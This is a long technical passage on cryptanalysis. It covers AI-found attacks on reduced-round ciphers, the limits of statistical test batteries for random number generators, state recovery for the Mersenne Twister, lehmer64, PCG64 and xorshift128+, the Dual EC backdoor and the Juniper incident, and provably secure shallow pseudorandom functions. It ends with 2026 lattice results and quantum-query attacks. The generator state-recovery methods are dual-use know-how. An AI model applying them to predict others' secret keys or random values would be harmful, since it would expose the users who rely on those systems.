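XORing an unknown key byte into all four bytes leaves their cross-ratio unchanged, because the cross-ratio depends only on differences. Replacing each byte with its reciprocal also leaves it unchanged, since 1/a ⊕ 1/c equals (a ⊕ c)/(ac) and the extra factors cancel. An attacker can therefore follow the cross-ratio through a key addition, a reciprocal and another key addition without knowing either key byte. Bao and colleagues used this to reduce both the time and the memory of the 2013 attack, and also found distinguishers for three and four rounds that need less data. They were surprised that nobody had used such a well-studied property in this kind of attack before.

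### Other ciphers, and all ten rounds

Language models have found practical attacks on some ciphers. Anthropic reports that an attack found by Mythos Preview recovers the key of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour when the cipher is cut from 24 rounds to 13. The attack needs fewer than 2^30 inputs, while the best earlier one needed 2^98 pairs. Meta used AI models on a weakened version of AEGIS-128L, a cipher built from AES rounds. According to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026), the resulting test covers four rounds with 65,536 encryptions, while the previous test covered two and used every permitted input.

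CryptanalysisBench measures this ability with 191 tasks, mostly on schemes from NIST competitions. Schneier's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reproduces the results for five models. Each model broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes with known practical attacks. Of the schemes without one, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. One attack exploits a previously unknown design flaw in SpoC, a scheme that encrypts messages and detects tampering.

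No comparable result exists for full AES. According to Nasr and Carlini, the best attack on all ten rounds gains about two bits. This biclique attack still covers every key but shares parts of the calculation between related keys. The machine that would need eleven trillion years to test every key separately would finish in just under three trillion with this attack. Someone who can measure the power use of a chip running AES may need far less time.

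Aumasson thinks Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack on AES matters more than its improvement of an old one. He expects that language models will not break any established cipher, partly because designers remove any mathematical structure an attacker could exploit. AES only partly fits this description, because its S-box has a short algebraic formula that the July attack depends on. But the formula eliminated only one byte of guessing in that attack, and MixColumns prevented it from eliminating another.

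On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they urged a faster move to post-quantum standards. Those standards replace public-key methods such as RSA and keep AES, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key cryptography.

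## Random number generators that pass the tests and can still be predicted

Designers of random number generators for simulations, games and programming languages usually check them with a fixed list of tests, called a test battery, whereas a cryptanalyst attacking AES looks for any test that works against that cipher. These generators start from a seed and keep an internal state, which they update each time they produce a number. The querier can't choose inputs and only reads the numbers in order.

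### What a battery measures

Each test reduces a long stretch of output to a single figure, such as the number of ones, and reports a p-value, the probability that truly random bits would give a figure at least as large. A million random bits contain 500,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 500. A count of 501,000 has a p-value of about 0.02, which proves little, while 505,000 has a p-value below 10^−23.

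NIST's *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* contains 15 tests and rejects a sequence if the p-value is below 0.01, so a perfect generator fails each test about once in a hundred sequences. L'Ecuyer and Simard (2007), who present the software library *TestU01* for testing generators, prefer to repeat a test with more data when the p-value looks suspicious, because a real defect usually moves it towards 0 or 1 exponentially fast. Their most demanding standard battery, BigCrush, has 106 tests.

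By definition, a pseudorandom generator must pass every efficient test, including those nobody has thought of. Tao and Barkeshli note in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) that Melissa O'Neill's permuted congruential generators (PCGs) pass the BigCrush test suite with as few as 49 bits of state. Someone who knows the algorithm can try all 2^49 states to find the one that fits the output. At a billion states a second, this takes a single processor core about six and a half days. BigCrush does not include this test or any other that uses knowledge of the generator's algorithm.

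L'Ecuyer and Simard say that no battery of tests can guarantee that a generator is good. They distinguish bad generators, which fail very simple tests, from good ones, which fail only tests that are hard to devise or impractical to run. NIST also warned in its document that testing is no substitute for cryptanalysis, but vendors kept presenting results from its tests as evidence of security. In April 2022, NIST (2022) decided to revise the document, in particular "rejecting its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators". Researchers still use the document's 15 tests for other purposes. *Random Number Generators in Advanced Optical Experiments* (2026), for example, uses them to compare generators for optics experiments.

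### Yao's theorem: predicting the next bit is enough

A next-bit test measures whether an algorithm can predict the next bit of a generator's output from the bits before it. In 1982, Andrew Yao proved that if no efficient algorithm can do this at any position with probability noticeably better than one half, then the output passes every efficient test of randomness.

The converse is easy, because a good predictor can be used as a distinguisher. The theorem's proof uses the same hybrid argument as the "exam" of Goldreich and colleagues. Each hybrid string has generator bits up to some position and random bits after it. If a test has advantage ε on ℓ bits of output, moving that position forward by one bit raises the test's probability of outputting "generator" by ε/ℓ on average.

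The predictor picks a position at random and reads the generator's bits before it. It fills that position and all later ones with random bits, then runs the test on the result. If the test outputs "generator", the predictor keeps the random bit at the chosen position as its prediction. Otherwise, it predicts the opposite bit. The prediction is correct with probability ½ + ε/ℓ, so the predictor's advantage over guessing is negligible only if ε is.

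The theorem means that every statistical flaw, however obscure, lets someone predict the generator's output slightly better than chance. It doesn't make testing any easier, because it covers all efficient predictors and nobody can run them all.

### 624 outputs of the Mersenne Twister

Python's `random` module uses the Mersenne Twister, which Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura published in 1998. It stores 624 words of 32 bits each, but one word contributes only a single bit, so the state has 19,937 bits. The generator makes each new word from the words 624, 623 and 227 places back. Every bit of the new word is an XOR of old bits.

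The generator scrambles each word in four steps, known as tempering, before outputting it. The last step shifts a copy of the word 18 places to the right and XORs it into the original. This leaves the top 18 bits unchanged and XORs the top 14 bits into the bottom 14. An attacker can see the top 14 bits, so they can undo the step by XORing those bits into the bottom 14 again. The other three steps are also reversible, so each output reveals one word of the state.

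After 624 consecutive outputs, or 2,496 bytes, the attacker has the whole state and can compute every later number in a fraction of a second. No method can always recover the state from fewer outputs, because 623 outputs contain 19,936 bits, one fewer than the state.

A program that reveals only one bit of each number, such as a coin-toss simulator, is hardly any safer. Each visible bit gives the attacker a linear equation in the 19,937 unknown bits of the state, and a desktop computer can recover the state from about 20,000 of these equations in minutes. AES would have the same weakness without its S-box, which is its only nonlinear step.

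The Mersenne Twister fails two of the 106 tests in BigCrush. *A Guideline on Pseudorandom Number Generation (PRNG) in the IoT* (2020) reports p-values above 1 − 10^−15 for both, and the failures recur with different seeds. Both tests measure linear complexity, the length of the shortest linear recurrence that reproduces a sequence of bits. The linear complexity of N random bits is about N/2, but for any one bit position of the Mersenne Twister it never exceeds 19,937, so the difference becomes obvious once N is well above 40,000.

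NIST's suite also has a linear complexity test, but it recommends blocks of at most 5,000 bits, which are too short to reveal the limit on the Mersenne Twister's linear complexity. *It is high time we let go of the Mersenne Twister* (2019) notes that the generator must also fail tests of the rank of large binary matrices. The generator passes the rank tests in BigCrush because their matrices have at most 5,000 rows.

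The generator fails two tests because it is linear, and that linearity also makes it completely predictable. Its score of 104 out of 106 does not reflect how serious the flaw is.

### Generators that pass BigCrush

The generator lehmer64 multiplies a 128-bit state by a constant and outputs the top 64 bits. Its promoters called it the fastest generator that passes BigCrush. In *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage (2020) recover the state of lehmer64 from three outputs with 31 arithmetic operations. Three successive states are the coordinates of a point on a three-dimensional lattice, or regular grid. The three outputs give the approximate position of this point, and rounding to the nearest lattice point gives the exact states.

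PCG64, the default generator in the scientific computing package NumPy, is much harder to predict. It updates its 128-bit state S by the rule

S → aS + c mod 2^128

where a is a fixed public multiplier and c is called the increment. To produce an output, it XORs the two halves of the state and rotates the result by 0 to 63 places, as the top six bits of the state dictate. O'Neill designed the family to pass BigCrush with plenty of room to spare, and said that predicting it should be "challenging", though she didn't claim cryptographic strength.

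An attacker who knows c could simply try all 2^64 values of the upper half of the state. Bouillaguet and colleagues reduced this to 2^37 guesses. Carries in multiplication and addition only move upwards, so the low bits of each state depend only on the low bits of the one before. An attacker who guesses the 19 lowest bits of one state therefore knows them in all later states. The attacker also guesses three rotations, which adds 18 bits. With these guesses, three outputs give enough high bits of a smaller congruential generator for the lattice method to work. The search took 23 core-minutes.

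In NumPy, c is normally secret as well. The attacker then needs 64 outputs, or 512 bytes, and an average of about 20,000 CPU-hours. When O'Neill sent Bouillaguet and colleagues a test sequence, their first attempt succeeded in 35 minutes on 512 nodes of a supercomputer, using 12,500 CPU-hours. O'Neill confirmed that the recovered seeds were correct.

| Generator | BigCrush | Outputs needed | Work |
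|---|---|---|---|
| Mersenne Twister | fails 2 of 106 tests | 624 of 32 bits | under a second |
| lehmer64 | passes | 3 of 64 bits | 31 arithmetic operations |
| PCG64, known increment | passes | 3 of 64 bits | 23 core-minutes |
| PCG64, secret increment | passes | 64 of 64 bits | about 20,000 CPU-hours |

The result of a battery can depend on which of a generator's bits are tested. The generator xorshift128+, which Chrome, Firefox and Safari adopted for JavaScript, had a reputation for passing BigCrush. *Xorshift1024\*, Xorshift1024+, Xorshift128+ and Xoroshiro128+ Fail Statistical Tests for Linearity* (2018) reports that it failed the linear complexity and matrix rank tests with all 100 seeds tried. Its output is the sum of two 64-bit numbers whose bits are linear in the state. The lowest bit of the sum is the XOR of the two lowest bits, since no carry reaches it. The lowest bits of 128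 consecutive outputs therefore give 128 linear equations, enough to find the 128-bit state.

Bouillaguet and colleagues don't think scientists should stop using PCG64 in simulations, where nobody is trying to predict the numbers. But passing a battery of statistical tests doesn't guarantee that a generator will give correct simulation results. In 1992, Alan Ferrenberg and colleagues simulated a model magnet whose exact behaviour they could calculate, and found that the choice of generator significantly changed the answer. One generator consistently gave energies that were too low.

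### A constant that lets its author predict the output

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, was meant for cryptography. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Computing sQ, the sum of s copies of Q, is easy, but finding s from Q and sQ is believed to be infeasible. The generator's state is a number s. It outputs the x-coordinate of sQ without its top 16 bits, and its next state is the x-coordinate of sP.

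Whoever chooses Q can arrange to know a number d for which P = dQ. This person takes one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, each of which gives at most one x-coordinate on the curve. For the right point, sQ, multiplying by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the x-coordinate of sP is the next state. The following output shows which candidate was right, and every later output is then predictable.

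In 2006, cryptographers found that the output is slightly biased because the generator discards too few bits. Apart from that bias, the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know d. A battery of statistical tests can't show whether somebody knows d, because the outputs are the same either way. Reading the code can't show this either, unless the designer can show that nobody could control how Q was chosen.

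NIST included Dual EC in its 2007 standard for random number generators after the US National Security Agency (NSA) championed it, as the magazine CIO reported. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicised the possible back door that year. NIST did not advise against using the generator until 2013, after newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It removed Dual EC from the 2015 revision of the standard, which approves only generators based on hash functions and block ciphers, according to NIST's *Random Number Generation Using DRBGs*.

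In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered the software for *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) and found that Juniper had used Dual EC with its own Q, which someone replaced in 2012. ScreenOS was supposed to hide Dual EC's output by passing it through a second generator, but a bug made it skip this step.

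The firewalls sent some of the raw output unencrypted when they set up a secure connection. An eavesdropper who knew d for the new Q could recover the state from it, compute the secret keys generated next and decrypt the traffic. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this by installing a Q of their own for which they knew d. Juniper's patch restored the earlier Q. Customers who saw only the output would not have noticed either replacement.

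### Training transformers to predict generators

Researchers have also trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict generators from examples. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, began with linear congruential generators that output their whole state. They tested each network on multipliers and increments absent from its training data, so it had to infer the rule from the sequence it was given. With 32-bit states, a two-layer network reached 100 per cent accuracy. The number of outputs needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of possible states.

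In these generators, the lowest bit repeats every two steps, the next every four, and so on, and the networks learned to use this pattern. Tao and colleagues analyzed a small network and found that its predictions relied most on the output 2^k places back, where 2^k was the largest power of two that fit within the visible outputs. The network copied the k lowest bits from that output and used other earlier outputs to work out the rest. Its accuracy therefore jumped whenever the number of visible outputs reached a power of two.

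A different kind of neural network has learned the Mersenne Twister's recurrence. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) reports that the trained weights identify the same three earlier words that the published recurrence uses. Running the network is no faster than computing the recurrence directly.

Tao and Barkeshli then trained networks on small versions of PCG with 16-bit states and 8-bit outputs. A network trained on one variant predicted almost perfectly after 128 outputs, and a network trained on several variants at once exceeded 90 per cent accuracy after 512. When a plain congruential generator output only the top bit of its 16-bit state, a network still predicted that bit with 95 per cent accuracy by the 256th output.

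The largest PCG tested had a 22-bit state, and predicting it took a network with 52 million parameters and 5.4 billion training numbers. Training from scratch stalled from 20 bits upwards, so training at those sizes started from networks already trained on smaller generators. At 20 bits, a network trained from scratch reached only 4 per cent accuracy after 640 outputs.

For a generator with m possible states, the networks needed about ½√m outputs to reach 90 per cent accuracy. For 22 bits this is 1,024 outputs, although about six contain enough information to determine the state, multiplier and increment. If the trend continued to PCG64's 128-bit state, a network would need 2^63 outputs, or about nine billion billion. Bouillaguet and colleagues needed 64, though they knew the multiplier. A transformer's failure to predict PCG64 would therefore be poor evidence that the generator is unpredictable.

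## Naor–Reingold and lattice functions: how simple a pseudorandom function can be

PCG64 needs only a multiplication, an addition and some bit shuffling for each output, but 512 bytes of output are enough to recover its state. The Goldreich–Goldwasser–Micali tree has a security proof, but evaluating it on a 128-bit input takes 128 generator calls in a row. Cryptographers have looked for functions that also have a security proof but need far fewer steps.

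Simplicity here means low circuit depth. A circuit is a network of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so with enough hardware the depth determines how long an answer takes, which matters for a chip that encrypts network traffic. Depth also matters for learning theory, because a shallow PRF would show that even very simple functions can be impossible to learn by querying them.

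### Raising a number to a secret power

Eleven of the numbers from 1 to 22 are squares modulo 23, and the product of any two of them, modulo 23, is also one of the eleven. Let the key be an exponent k, and let F(x) = x^k modulo 23 for x in this group. If k = 7, then F(2) = 13, because 2^7 = 128 leaves remainder 13 when divided by 23, and F(4) = 8.

These two answers let the querier distinguish F from a random function. Since 4 = 2², F(4) must be the square of F(2), and 13² = 169 is indeed 8 modulo 23. A random function on the group passes this check with probability 1/11, or about 2^−256 if the group has 2^256 elements. The querier can choose both inputs in advance, so the function fails even against queriers who must submit all their queries at once.

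In a large group, a distinguisher given pairs (x, x^k) for random x almost never gets both x and x² among the inputs. The decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption is that, given g, g^k and a random x, no efficient algorithm can distinguish x^k from a random group element. Under this assumption the power function is a weak PRF, which is enough for the scheme that encrypts m by sending a random r with F(r) ⊕ m. In Bogdanov and Rosen's proof for that scheme, the only other source of advantage for an attacker is the chance that the r used for the message under attack is also used for another message. This chance is about 2^−88 for 2^40 messages and 128-bit values of r.

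The DDH assumption is plausible only in suitable groups. In *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, Naor and Reingold work modulo a large prime P, in a group of Q elements, where Q is a smaller prime. DDH fails in the group of all nonzero numbers modulo P because anyone can test whether a number is a square. The result is a square if x or k is even when written as an exponent of g, which happens three quarters of the time, while a random element is a square only half the time.

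### One secret exponent for each input bit

Naor and Reingold turned this weak PRF into a full one. The key consists of random numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ modulo Q, and an n-bit input selects which of them to multiply:

F(x) = g^(a₀ · product of all aᵢ with xᵢ = 1)

For example, take g = 2 modulo 23, where Q = 11, and the key a₀ = 3, a₁ = 2, a₂ = 5, a₃ = 7. The input 101 selects a₁ and a₃, so the exponent is 3 · 2 · 7 = 42. Because 2^11 = 1 in this group, we can reduce the exponent modulo 11, which gives 9. So F(101) = 2^9 = 512, which is 6 modulo 23.

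The proof treats the function as a tree. The root holds h = g^a₀. At level i, a left child holds the same element as its parent, and a right child holds that element raised to the power aᵢ. In the example, the path for 101 starts at 8, moves to 8² = 18, stays at 18, and ends at 18^7 = 6. The querier can choose which powers apply but not the element they apply to, so it can't ask for the same power of both x and x².

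Suppose the nodes at some level hold independent random elements h₁, h₂ and so on. Their children hold the pairs (h₁, h₁^aᵢ), (h₂, h₂^aᵢ), …, which are what a distinguisher receives when it attacks the power function with random inputs. Under DDH these pairs are computationally indistinguishable from independent random elements, so we can replace them with such elements and move on to the next level, as in the proof for the original tree.

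All nodes at a level share one exponent, and this makes the bound much better than the tree's. Given a single challenge (g^a, B, C), where C is either B^a or random, a tester can make as many new pairs as it likes. It draws random numbers d and e for each pair and computes

B′ = B^d · g^e and C′ = C^d · (g^a)^e

If C = B^a, then C′ = (B′)^a. Otherwise C′ differs from (B′)^a by a factor raised to the random power d, which makes it a fresh random element because Q is prime. A million pairs are therefore no easier to recognise than one pair. Naor and Reingold credit this step to Victor Shoup. If ε is the largest advantage of any comparably fast test against DDH, then

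advantage of D ≤ n · ε

The loss no longer depends on the number of queries, which now affects only the tester's running time. For 128-bit inputs and 2^40 queries, the loss is a factor of 2^7, compared with 2^47 for the tree.

The outputs are group elements, and a final hash turns them into ordinary strings of random-looking bits. The key holder computes each group element with two products. The first multiplies the selected numbers aᵢ modulo Q to get an exponent. The second multiplies entries from a precomputed table of h, h², h⁴, h⁸ and so on, using the entries where the exponent's binary digit is 1. Together, the products take about as much work as two modular exponentiations.

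A constant-depth circuit can compute both products if it has threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a given number of their inputs are 1. The depth stays the same however long the inputs are, although the number of gates grows. Complexity theorists call this class of circuits TC⁰.

Naor and Reingold's other function is secure if factoring is hard. It uses two secret numbers for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and raises a square g to the product of the numbers that match the input, modulo a product of two large primes. The output is a single bit, the XOR of a secret subset of the result's bits. Naor, Reingold and Alon Rosen later extended the output, using one modular multiplication for each additional bit.

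A large quantum computer would break both functions, because Shor's algorithm factors numbers and finds the exponent of a group element. A querier who can find exponents needs only four queries to break the DDH function. In the example, the exponents at 000, 100, 001 and 101 are 3, 6, 10 and 9. The product of the first and last is 27 and the product of the middle two is 60, which are both 5 modulo 11. The two products always agree modulo 11 because each equals a₀² · a₁ · a₃.

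### Multiplying matrices and rounding

In 2012, Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen published a shallow PRF with no known efficient quantum attack. It rests on learning with errors (LWE), a problem that Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *TAPAS*, describe in two versions. A secret vector s contains n numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random vector a and the number

b = a · s + e modulo q

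where a · s is the sum of the products of matching entries and e is a small random error. One version of the problem is to find s, and the other is to tell the samples from random numbers. Without the errors, about n samples would give s by solving linear equations.

A PRF can't add fresh errors, because it has to give the same answer to a repeated query. Banerjee and colleagues used rounding instead. Suppose q = 1000, s = (3, 5) and a = (120, 17). Then a · s = 445, and an error of 2 makes it 447. Keeping only the first of the three digits gives 4 in both cases. Errors of at most 3 change that digit for at most 3 per cent of values, and a much larger q makes this fraction negligible. So the rounded exact value is as hard to recognise as the rounded noisy one.

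Rounding a · S, where S is a secret matrix, gives another weak PRF. Someone who could choose the inputs would query a, a′ and a + a′, and would find that the first two answers add up to the third, give or take 1 in each position. The full PRF therefore uses the same kind of tree as Naor and Reingold's. Its key is a random vector a and one matrix Sᵢ of small numbers for each input bit, and

F(x) = round(a · product of all Sᵢ with xᵢ = 1)

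In the proof, a node's right child holds the node's vector times Sᵢ, plus errors that the real function doesn't have. Under the LWE assumption, these children look random, so the proof can replace them with random vectors one level at a time. The rounding at the end hides the difference between the function with errors and the real one.

The rounding is essential. If F returned the unrounded vectors, a querier could ask for pairs of inputs that differ only in the last bit. In each pair, one answer would be the other multiplied by the last matrix. About n pairs would normally determine that matrix, and one more would confirm it.

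The errors also cause the main drawback, which is that q must be large. Each later matrix enlarges an error made near the root, and the final rounding has to remove the enlarged error. Small matrix entries limit this growth but can't prevent it. If each matrix can enlarge errors 256-fold, then 128 of them can enlarge an error by a factor of 2^1024, so q needs more than a thousand bits.

Multiplying 128 matrices in pairs takes seven rounds. Matrix products depend on the order, and nobody has a constant-depth method for the general case. Banerjee and colleagues also gave a version that replaces the matrices with polynomials whose products don't depend on the order. This version can be computed in TC⁰, but it relies on Ring-LWE, a form of LWE with extra algebraic structure.

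### AND, OR and NOT gates are too simple

The simplest constant-depth circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. Such circuits, when their size is polynomial in the number of input bits, form the class AC⁰. This class contains no PRF, because two queries are enough to distinguish any function in it from a random one.

Consider a function with 1,000 input bits that is an OR of many ANDs, each of ten bits. The distinguisher queries a random input, flips one random bit and queries again. If the first output is 1, then some AND is satisfied, and only flipping one of its ten bits can turn the output to 0. At most ten of the 1,000 flips therefore change a 1 to a 0. Every change from 0 to 1 is the reverse of one of these, so the output changes with probability at most 2 per cent. A random function's output changes half the time, so the distinguisher's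 advantage is at least 0.48.

Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan proved that all circuits in AC⁰ are similarly insensitive, and used this to learn them from random examples. They wrote each circuit's output as +1 or −1. Any function with these outputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the XOR of some subset of the input bits, also written as +1 or −1. The weight of a parity is its correlation with the function, which is the quantity a linear distinguisher measures in a block cipher. The squares of the weights add up to 1.

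A random function's squared correlations are spread over all 2^n subsets, so each correlation is only about 2^(−n/2). For a circuit in AC⁰, nearly all the squared correlation is on small subsets, whose size grows only as a power of log n. The learner estimates the correlation for each small subset from the examples, multiplies each subset's parity by its estimated correlation, and predicts the sign of the sum.

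The number of small subsets is quasi-polynomial, meaning n raised to a power of log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. For 1,000 input bits, there are 167 million subsets of at most three bits. A quasi-polynomial-time attack can therefore break any weak PRF in AC⁰, though such a PRF might still withstand every polynomial-time attack.

### From parity gates to threshold gates

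A parity changes whenever one of its bits flips, so AC⁰ circuits can't compute the parity of a long input. Adding parity gates gives a larger class of circuits, for which flipping one bit no longer works as a test. But in 2016, Marco Carmosino and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial algorithm that learns these circuits from chosen queries.

Their algorithm grew out of proofs that such circuits can't compute certain functions. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich had noticed that the known proofs of this kind contain a fast test that takes the complete table of a function, accepts a good share of all functions, and rejects every function the circuits can compute. They called such proofs natural. A distinguisher can query a function at every setting of a few input bits and run the test on the resulting table.

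If a class contains PRFs that resist subexponential attacks, then no natural proof can show that the class is weaker than general polynomial-size circuits. TC⁰ is such a class if factoring is hard enough, because it contains Naor and Reingold's functions, which are also hard to learn.

| Gates in a constant-depth circuit | Attack with chosen queries | What random examples allow |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | two queries | learning in quasi-polynomial time |
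| the same, with parity | learning in quasi-polynomial time | weak PRF candidates proposed in 2014 |
| the same, with remainders modulo 2 and 3 | depends on the function | weak PRF candidates proposed in 2018 |
| threshold gates | none if DDH or factoring is hard | none if DDH or factoring is hard |

### Adding modulo 2, then modulo 3

Dan Boneh, Yuval Ishai and colleagues proposed the 2018 candidates in *Exploring Crypto Dark Matter*. They wanted functions that several computers could evaluate jointly, with each holding only a share of the key. Linear steps are efficient in that setting, but a fully linear function is easy to break. Their main candidate therefore uses two linear steps with different moduli.

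The key is a matrix of zeros and ones. Each row selects some of the input bits to XOR, and the output is the number of rows whose XOR is 1, modulo 3. With the rows 110, 011, 101 and 111, the input 101 gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the output is 2. The XORs are linear modulo 2 and the sum is linear modulo 3, but each step is far from linear in the other modulus.

Boneh and colleagues proposed this only as a weak PRF. The all-zero input always gives 0, so one chosen query is enough to raise suspicion. A stronger test uses the parities again. Suppose the matrix has 256 rows. The querier sets all but nine input bits to 0 and queries the 512 settings of those nine. For each of the 512 parities on the nine bits, it adds up the answers modulo 3, negating each answer where the parity is 1.

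Modulo 3, the keyed function is a sum of 256 parities and a constant. Each of these terms contributes to only one of the 512 totals, so at most 257 totals are nonzero. For a random function, each total is zero with probability one third, so about 341 are nonzero, with a standard deviation of about 11. The querier can therefore almost always tell the two apart. A distinguisher that receives only random inputs can't run this test, because the test needs inputs that differ only in the same nine positions. Boneh and colleagues proposed a separate candidate with a third layer for users who need a full PRF.

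They also proposed a weak PRF with a much shorter key of n bits. Let w be the number of positions in which both the key and the input have a 1. The function XORs w modulo 2 with the last bit of (w modulo 3). The output is 0 if w modulo 6 is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 if it is 3, 4 or 5.

This function has a small bias. About half the key's bits are 1, so for a random input w is the number of heads in about n/2 coin tosses. Each toss makes the remainder more evenly distributed, but leaves about 87% of the unevenness. In 2021, Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues proved that the resulting advantage is at least 2^(−0.105n). For n = 256, the length suggested for 128-bit security on optimistic assumptions, this is about 2^−27 from a single answer. Around 2^54 answers on random inputs are enough to detect the bias.

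Cheon and colleagues also attacked a space-saving form of the main candidate, in which each row of the matrix is a shifted copy of the one before. Their heuristic argument gives an advantage of more than 2^(−0.21n), or about 2^−54 for n = 256, which would take about 2^108 answers to detect. They proposed simple repairs for both functions that keep the circuits equally shallow. In 2023, Thomas Johansson, Willi Meier and Vu Nguyen applied differential cryptanalysis to functions of this family. The 2021 attacks still take exponential time, so they affect the choice of key length more than the idea of mixing moduli. But no theorem connects these candidates to an older problem such as factoring, and confidence in them depends on how much effort people have put into attacking them.

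### The assumptions in December 2026

Naor and Reingold's functions are as secure as DDH and factoring, and most deployed public-key cryptography depends on the same two families of problems. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 probably concern those families. The companies said that the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematical principles, and both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They told the US government before the announcement and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't work out whether longer numbers would restore the lost security, or whether DDH is affected at all.

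The announcement also distinguishes these weaknesses from lattice results that Anthropic had published five days earlier. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and solving LWE amounts to finding the grid point near a given target. Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE, which NIST's main post-quantum standards use, correspond to grids with extra symmetry.

Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this symmetry. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it solves some versions of both problems in time n^(O(log n)), where n is the degree of the polynomials and the rank (the number of polynomials) is fixed. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, initially concluded that the two problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial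 Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update, according to which the running time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank.

The standards use small polynomials, with n equal to 256 in ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that an attack on even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The formula n^(log₂ n) gives only 2^64, but it leaves out the constants and the effect of the rank. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of these standards to do nothing for now, since rushed changes carry a greater risk.

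The result matters more for the theory of shallow PRFs. The version of Banerjee and colleagues' function that can be computed in TC⁰ relies on Ring-LWE. If the algorithm extends to the very large moduli this version needs, a quantum distinguisher would break that version in quasi-polynomial time.

In theory, there is also a new classical attack on structured lattices. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which implied that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses the algorithm from that refutation to derive a subexponential attack on some forms of Ring-LWE. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses,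 which includes every formula a computer could store.

Other recent results make lattice problems look harder. In August, OpenAI proved that it is NP-hard to find a lattice point whose distance from a target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the minimum, where n is the dimension. Peikert explains in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026) that people using AI models raised this factor to nearly √n within days. Cryptography needs related problems to be hard for somewhat larger factors, such as n or n^1.5, where NP-hardness is very unlikely. However, known efficient algorithms only achieve factors close to 2^n. A claimed quantum attack on all these problems also appeared in August, but its proof was flawed.

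Trained neural networks have made some progress on LWE itself. Saxena and colleagues describe attacks that combine 4n intercepted samples into millions of new ones and train a network on them to predict b from a. If the network does better than chance, the attackers, who began with only random samples, can query it at inputs of their choice to extract the secret. These attacks match or beat older methods for some weakened versions of LWE in which most entries of the secret are zero.

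Anthropic reported no better attack, classical or quantum, on the mainstream systems that use lattices without the extra symmetry. The Cryptography Incident Review Group considers this meaningful evidence for the security of those systems. The matrix version of Banerjee and colleagues' PRF relies on such lattices, but it needs seven rounds of matrix multiplication for a 128-bit input.

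## Even–Mansour and Feistel ciphers under quantum queries

An attack on Naor and Reingold's functions with Shor's algorithm collects ordinary answers and then processes them on a quantum computer. An attacker gains a different kind of power if the keyed function itself accepts quantum inputs. A few hundred quantum queries are then enough to recover the keys of some ciphers that withstand billions of billions of ordinary queries.

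### Superposition queries

An ordinary n-bit register holds one string, but a register of n quantum bits (qubits) can hold a superposition, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each of the 2^n strings. An amplitude can be negative. Measuring the register returns a single string, with probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size, and destroys the rest of the superposition.

In a superposition query, the querier sends a register holding a superposition of inputs and a second register for the output, and the keyed system XORs F(x) into the second register for every x at once. If all inputs had equal amplitudes, the result is an equal superposition of all pairs (x, F(x)). Measuring it immediately gives one random pair, which is no more useful than an ordinary answer at a random input. Kaplan, Leurent and colleagues (2016) point out in *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using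 Quantum Period Finding* that measuring these 2n qubits can reveal only 2n bits. To gain anything from the superposition, the querier has to make the amplitudes of unwanted strings cancel before measuring.

*Quantum Attacks without Superposition Queries* (Bonnetain, Hosoyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes two models. In Q1, the attacker has a quantum computer but can make only classical queries to the keyed system. In Q2, the attacker can also query the keyed system in superposition. In both models, the attacker can compute any public part of a cipher in superposition on its own machine.

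### The hidden period in the Even–Mansour cipher

The cipher of Shimon Even and Yishay Mansour uses a public permutation P, which anyone can compute in both directions, and two secret n-bit keys:

E(x) = P(x ⊕ k₁) ⊕ k₂

AES has a similar structure, since it alternates public rounds with round keys. The security proof treats P as a random permutation that the attacker can also query. Querying the cipher at x and P at u tests one candidate for k₁, namely x ⊕ u. With ordinary queries, the attacker needs about 2^n such pairs, which takes about 2^(n/2) queries to each of the cipher and P.

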